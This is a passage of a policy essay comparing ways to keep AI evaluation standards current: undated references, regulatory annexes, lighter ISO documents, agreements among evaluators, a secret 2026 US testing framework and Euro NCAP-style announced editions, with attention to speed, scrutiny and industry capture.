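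This would force developers to test more often, and somebody would have to notice when an assumption failed. The developer would usually know first but would have a reason to keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly and occasional deep reviews of those that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

### A stable rule with a changeable annex

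Legislators can also keep a requirement in the law and leave the test method to another document. How fast the method can change then depends on how the law cites that document. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 19790:2012", means only that edition. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 19790", means the latest edition, so a new edition applies without an amendment to the law.

Undated references let the law keep up with a standard quickly, but they also let a committee change the law without a vote in parliament. Legislators who approved the 2012 edition have not seen the 2025 one. The committee is unelected, and some of its members may work for firms that the law regulates. It could tighten a test and put a manufacturer in breach, or loosen the test and leave the public less protected. American federal agencies are therefore allowed to incorporate only a particular edition into their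 regulations.

A public body can instead keep the changeable part in its own annex. When NIST issued its encryption standard FIPS 140-2 in May 2001, it listed the approved methods in a separate annex. That November, NIST approved AES, now the most widely used of these methods, and could add it to the annex without reissuing the standard. The main text took almost 18 years to replace. An annex lets officials update the details quickly, but it doesn't speed up the correction of a fault in the main text.

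The EU's AI Act applies the same division to a numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament and the member states normally have three months to block. This is much faster than amending the Act, and elected politicians can still object.

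Whoever maintains an annex to a law gains a good deal of power. If the law requires safeguards for any model that solves half of the hacking tasks listed in the annex, the maintainer can weaken the law by choosing harder tasks, because fewer models will reach half. The maintainer should therefore have to publish older models' results on both the old and new tasks with each change, even though this slows revision.

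### Lighter documents

ISO and its European counterpart CEN publish several kinds of document that need less agreement than a full standard:

| Document | Who has to agree | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | Two-thirds of participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Review at least every five years |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote | Review within three years |
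| Publicly available specification | A simple majority of the same members | Three years, extendable once to six |
| Workshop agreement | The people who took part in the workshop | Three years, usually extendable once to six |

The first two of the lighter documents skip the 12-week vote of all ISO members. A workshop agreement also bypasses the committee, and a motivated group can finish one in about a year. But fewer countries and interests examine the text. A company can propose a workshop, pay for much of it and send several experts, so the result may reflect the views of those motivated enough to attend.

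A lighter document can fill the gap while a committee works on the full standard. Carmakers had a safety standard for parts that break, but driver-assistance systems can also cause accidents when nothing is broken, for instance because a camera misreads a shadow. ISO published a specification on such hazards, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. This gave engineers an agreed text about three and a half years earlier, and the committee could learn from how they used it.

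A specification's limited lifetime is useful for AI because a committee has to convert, replace or withdraw an old one. But a specification has less legal effect than a full standard. Under the AI Act, only a full European standard can give companies a presumption of conformity, so companies that need legal certainty would still have to wait for one.

NIST has tried to shorten the drafting stage. It writes a first text with public input, which it calls a zero draft, and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. This could save a good deal of time, but it can't shorten the voting, and the body's committee may rewrite the text. NIST expects to have no more influence over the final standard than any ordinary contributor to a national delegation.

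In one of these drafts, on testing AI systems, NIST plans to give a general framework for designing suitable tests. It doesn't intend to prescribe particular methods, because methods are changing too fast. That should help the standard last, but two laboratories could both follow it and still produce scores that aren't comparable.

NIST issues more detailed guidance under its own name. It published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024, a revised draft in January 2025, and a draft on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. Anyone can comment on these drafts, but NIST decides what to do with the comments, so it can revise within months. The guidance is voluntary and has not been through an international vote.

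### Agreements among evaluators

Public institutes have also begun to agree on methods. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published the best-practice document 20 months later, in July 2026. Europe's AI committee took about twice as long to produce its first standard.

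The members also test models together. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 2025 exercise covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and hacking. These exercises were mainly about methods. In the first, the institutes found that small differences in how they ran a test could affect the results, a problem that a committee could easily miss if it only discussed a protocol's wording.

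Joint testing makes different institutes' results easier to compare at a given time, but it doesn't by itself link this year's results to last year's. No institute has to adopt what the others learn, and the members are still working out basic questions. According to AISI, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous material and details that could contaminate the test. The French institute advises evaluators who are short of time or computing power to first establish which decision the test should inform.

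AI companies don't belong to the network, which limits their direct influence, but governments can put pressure on their own institutes. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that officials at the American centre recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money.

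The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of private organisations that assess AI models, issued its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party assessments. These conditions should go out of date slowly, because evaluators will need enough access to the model whatever the test is. A small group with similar interests can also agree on them much faster than ISO's members could.

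Getting developers to accept them is difficult. In September 2026, NPR still described outside evaluators as working without uniform rules, with much less power than the companies and with possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator who insists on AEF-1 may lose the work to one who doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also supports third-party assessments to confirm a developer's claims, make the methods more robust or supply missing expertise, but only "where appropriate", and in practice the developer usually decides when that is.

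Brundage and colleagues suggest having evaluators disclose their financial ties, using standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would make AEF-1 or something like it harder to ignore, but it would also bring back some of the official approval that the evaluators had avoided.

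### The American framework of August 2026

Governments can move fastest when they don't need anyone else's vote. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

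The framework document is dated 31 July, 59 days after the order. Europe's AI committee took about 20 times as long to produce its first standard, although the two texts are hardly comparable in scope. Stanciuc reported that a White House official had confirmed the agencies met the deadline. But Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

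Very little has come out since. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records unless an exemption applies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Protect Democracy requests the records |
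| 1 September | It sues four government bodies |
| By 15 September | The government releases 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out |
| 30 October | The government withholds all 30 records that it found on the narrowed request, including the framework |

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the September release revealed little more than the names of two officials involved. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused in October to release information on the framework, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before.

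The government did have to describe what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list, which revealed that the framework is seven pages long and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials seem to have started clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

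The list doesn't show what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. The government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

Companies and officials do not have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell what Astra had to do or how it scored.

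Allen argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. This claim goes further than the order, which lets developers decline to take part. But Allen points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, so a developer may not feel free to decline.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from following revisions. The order tells the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can presumably change it at any time. If the NSA raised its threshold, fewer models would count as covered, and outsiders would see neither the change nor the reason. Developers helped to design the framework and may see their own assessments, so they could know more about such a change than the public. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticised this combination of a classified benchmark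 and industry input soon after the order.

Contamination and the risk of helping attackers are good reasons to keep a test's tasks secret, but not everything else about it. In October 2026, Scale AI published results from DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the American government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale kept the data private but disclosed the number of questions (600), who had reviewed them, the average score of about 30 models (roughly 50%), and the best score (67%). The government could likewise publish the number of tasks in its hacking benchmark, a version number, and a notice whenever the threshold changes.

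The NSA director currently has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the benchmark classified but adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but probably far less than a public standards process.

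Since then, the administration has set deadlines for a separate voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. On 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories would hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these public deadlines, but the companies will choose their own auditors, and the announcement didn't include the standards.

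### New editions announced years ahead

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and rates them with up to five stars, changes its tests on a published schedule. Its members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. It consults carmakers, but they are not members. In 2022 it published its plans up to 2030, with new rules due in 2023, 2026 and 2029.

Advance notice gives manufacturers time to redesign their cars. In early 2024, for example, Euro NCAP announced that from 2026 a car would need physical controls for basic functions such as indicators and wipers to get the best marks. A manufacturer that had moved these functions to a touchscreen had almost two years to respond, and couldn't easily complain that the testers had changed the rules to suit a competitor.

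Each Euro NCAP rating carries the year of the test, because the standard for five stars changes over time. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005. Fiat was still selling it in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it no stars. The car had changed little, but the tests had become harder and now also covered technology that helps drivers avoid crashes. Without the year, a buyer could have taken the old five stars to mean that the Punto was as safe as a new five-star car.

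The Punto also shows a downside of revising sooner. Ratings are easy to compare only within an edition, unless testers retest old cars. A schedule also makes it easier for manufacturers to design for the test, as they did with the American small overlap test, because they know years in advance what to prepare for.

AI testers could adopt the dated label immediately with almost no effort. "Passed the 2026 hacking test" is more informative than "passed the hacking test", although a year is too coarse a label when a test can saturate in weeks. The three-year cycle would not work. Carmakers need long notice to redesign parts and factories, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model in weeks or months. An institute could announce a new edition every six months, publish the kinds of danger it will cover, and keep the tasks secret until testing starts. It would still need an emergency procedure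 for dangers that appear between editions.

### How the six compare

These ratings are judgements from the cases above, and a well-run example of any method could do better than its row suggests.

| Method | Speed | Public scrutiny | Comparability | Exposure to capture by the firms tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in review or expiry | Years, and often late | High if the law requires a public review | Good between reviews | Moderate: firms can lobby at each review or let a rule lapse |
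| Stable rule with an annex | Weeks to months | Depends on whether the keeper publishes changes | At risk from frequent changes | Moderate: firms need to influence only the keeper |
| Lighter documents | From about a year | Lower than for a full standard | Good while the text stays the same, if it fixes the method | High for workshop agreements, lower for the others |
| Agreements among evaluators | Months to two years | Mixed, since publication is voluntary | Better between institutes, no better over time | Low for public institutes, higher for evaluators who depend on developers |
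| Government order | 59 days in the American case | Almost none in the American case | Outsiders cannot judge | High: developers help with the design and few others can check it |
| Announced editions | Every three years for cars | High | Good within an edition, poor across editions | Low to moderate: firms have no vote but can prepare for the test |

Some of these drawbacks follow from what makes the method fast. A workshop agreement is quick because few people have to agree, so it can't also have the authority of an international vote. The secrecy of the American framework is different, since the agencies moved fast mainly because they had a short deadline and few decision-makers. They could have published at least part of the seven pages on 1 August without missing the deadline, although officials might have argued for longer over a text they expected to defend in public.
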